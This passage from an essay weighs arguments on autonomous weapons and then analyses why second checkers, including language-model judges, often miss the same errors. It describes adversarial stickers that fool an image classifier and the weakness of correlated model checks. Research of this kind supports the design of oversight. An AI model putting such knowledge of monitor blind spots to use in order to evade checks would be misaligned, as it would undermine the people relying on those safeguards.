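The roboticist Ronald Arkin makes the best-known case for machines in such decisions. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he argues that robots could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot does not need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target. Its designers can leave out fear and anger, and it can combine information from more sources than a person can. He also argues that robots "need not be vulnerable" to scenario fulfilment, and cites the Vincennes as an example of the damage it can do.

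Arkin supports his view of soldiers with a 2006 survey by the US Army's Surgeon General. About 10 per cent of the soldiers and marines in Iraq admitted to mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property, and very angry soldiers were about twice as likely to do so. The survey is good evidence that anger is associated with misconduct, but it is weak evidence of how often frightened people misread their instruments, and none of the five disasters resulted from anger at civilians.

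Arkin also concedes that major problems remain, including how a machine would distinguish combatants from civilians and who would be responsible for its actions. In a later exchange, he wrote that he did not favour autonomous weapons as such, but found the present level of civilian casualties unacceptable.

Noel Sharkey, a British professor of artificial intelligence, thinks it is misleading to describe robots in human terms. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), he quotes a Pentagon official who praised robots because they are not afraid and do not forget their orders, and replies that the same is true of a landmine and his washing machine. Arkin's design includes a variable called "guilt", which rises when the robot breaks a rule and disables the robot's weapons once it passes a limit. Sharkey thinks this variable is no more a moral emotion than the setting on a thermostat.

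Sharkey's main practical objection is that robots lack the senses and common sense to recognise a civilian. His example is Harpy, an Israeli weapon that seeks out and attacks enemy radars but cannot tell whether a radar stands on an anti-aircraft station or the roof of a school. The objection is strong in the case of the Vincennes, whose Aegis system could not tell an airliner from a fighter. But software has improved a great deal since 2012, and Sharkey's doubts about common sense are less convincing for language models than for the robots of that time.

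Sharkey also objected to the phrase "designed without emotions" because it implied that robots would otherwise have them, which he considered plainly wrong. But Anthropic's researchers later found emotion-like patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that nobody had deliberately built in. Developers can therefore no longer assume that a machine is free of such influences just because they did not add any.

The philosopher Peter Asaro accepts that fear and stress cause mistakes, but in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012) he argues that a person should still make the decision to kill. He points out that remote control already takes soldiers out of danger without automating that decision. If a machine could identify targets better than people can, it could advise the person who makes the final decision. Asaro also separates whether machines can make such decisions well from whether they ought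 to make them at all. In his view, nobody should be killed without a considered human decision, even if a machine has a better record.

The accidents give only limited support to Asaro's practical proposals. The commanders on Sakhalin were on the ground, and an unarmed airliner posed no danger to them, yet they still ordered the attack. People who are out of physical danger can still fear for their careers. Aegis was already an adviser in Asaro's sense, but its users did not look at what it displayed. Asaro recognises part of this problem when he says that a hurried, poorly trained person who approves targets on a screen may be no better than an automaton. His moral argument does not depend on error rates, so the five accidents can neither confirm nor refute it.

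*Crimes of Dispassion* argues that autonomous weapons would also affect the people who use them, by strengthening three conditions that make killing easier: approval from someone in authority, routine, and seeing the victims as less than human. If so, the people who wrote orders like the 17:53 one might write more of them.

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), the defence analyst Paul Scharre concentrates on safety. He expects machines to outperform people in the conditions they were designed for, but to fail badly outside them because they cannot set their instructions aside and adapt. A person who has to approve each shot can stop a faulty weapon before it does more harm, but this protection is unreliable. For example, the Patriot crew who shot down the British Tornado could have held their fire.

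### Failings that machines add

Scharre measures the danger of an autonomous system by the harm it can do between the moment it starts to fail and the moment someone can correct it. A faster system can do more harm in that time. On USS Gettysburg, where the cease-fire order took almost five minutes, the crew launched two missiles. An automatic system that fired every ten seconds at aircraft it had misidentified could have launched about 30 in five minutes, if it had enough missiles and targets.

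Adversaries can also deceive machines. In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign, and an image classifier mistook it for a speed limit sign in about 85 per cent of the frames they filmed from a moving car. Few human drivers would have made that mistake. Adversaries can fool people in other ways, but an enemy who obtains a copy of a machine's software can test thousands of tricks in private, and one that works will probably work on every machine running that software.

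Copies of a program can also make identical errors without an enemy causing them. Scharre warns that if one weapon has a flaw, others of the same type may fail at the same time, and large numbers of them could attack friendly forces. Two captains might interpret the same situation differently, as Rogers and Carlson did, but copies of a program given the same data would usually agree, even when they were wrong.

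### Two checkers that miss the same errors

A common safeguard for an irreversible action is a second check, but its value depends on whether the checkers make the same mistakes. Suppose that each of two checkers misses a proportion p of errors, and that their misses have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they always miss the same ones. The proportion that both miss is:

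p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If two checkers each miss 10 per cent of errors and their misses are independent, both miss the same error 1 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1). If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, this rises to 5.5 per cent (0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9). The second checker then catches 45 per cent of the errors the first missed, instead of 90 per cent.

Researchers have found similar correlations among language models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models that judge which of two answers is better. The errors of leading models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between models in Google's Gemini family. At that correlation, two checkers that each miss 10 per cent would both miss 4.8 per cent. Buying the second checker from another company may therefore add little protection.

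Adding more models of the same kind soon stops helping. If n checkers have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models, so they are worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Even an unlimited number of models with that correlation would be worth only 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6.

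Asking one model repeatedly helps even less than asking different models. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models estimated unfamiliar quantities. Thirty estimates from one model were equivalent to only 1.1 to 1.3 independent estimates, while thirty from different models were equivalent to about 1.65.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often 71 models chose the same wrong answer on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected from random choice among the wrong options. The 60 per cent figure cannot replace ρ in the formula, because it does not measure how often two models are wrong on the same question. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models shared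 more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. As models improve, they may therefore make fewer errors but become less useful as checks on one another.

Average correlations can also understate the risk that every checker fails at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that 15 leading models in one test were all wrong on the same 3.3 per cent of questions. A standard statistical model based on their average correlation of 0.46 predicted only 0.11 per cent. Some of the gap could come from questions with a wrong official answer, which would make every model seem to fail together. But a few questions that mislead almost every model would also produce such a gap.

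People's errors overlap too. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 programmers separately wrote the same program, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. In more than 1,200 of a million tests, two or more of the programs failed on the same input, far more often than if their errors had been independent. People also gain little from asking themselves the same question twice. In 2008 Edward Vul and Harold Pashler found that a person's immediate second guess at a fact was worth about a tenth as much as a guess from someone else. When the second guess came three weeks later, it was worth about a third as much as someone else's.

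There are few direct comparisons between people and language models. Kim and colleagues cite work by Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett, who found that models' responses to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did. Creative answers are not errors, so this is only indirect evidence that people check one another's errors better than models do. People who can hear one another may also stop judging independently, as the four men who believed the airliner was descending may have done.

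The best second checker may be one that fails in a different way from the first. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of smaller, freely available ones. At that correlation, if a leading model misses 10 per cent of errors and a smaller model misses 30 per cent, about 4 per cent of errors would get past both, compared with 4.8 per cent for two leading models. But a weak checker may also raise more false alarms, and the paper notes that more independent evidence does not always make a majority vote more accurate.

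A person may be a good partner for a machine because the two tend to make different mistakes. In 2020 Robert Geirhos and colleagues found that different image-recognition programs tended to misclassify the same pictures, but that the programs' errors overlapped with people's only slightly more than expected by chance. The benefit disappears if the person simply accepts the machine's answer.

The rule for handling disagreement between checkers also matters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. A majority vote was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, against 90.5 per cent for the best single model, because the models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong answer. But at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. If any disagreement had stopped the process, a wrong answer could have passed unchallenged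 on at most 1.6 per cent of them. Such a rule would cause many needless delays. These would matter little before a take-off, but a warship under attack could be sunk during one.
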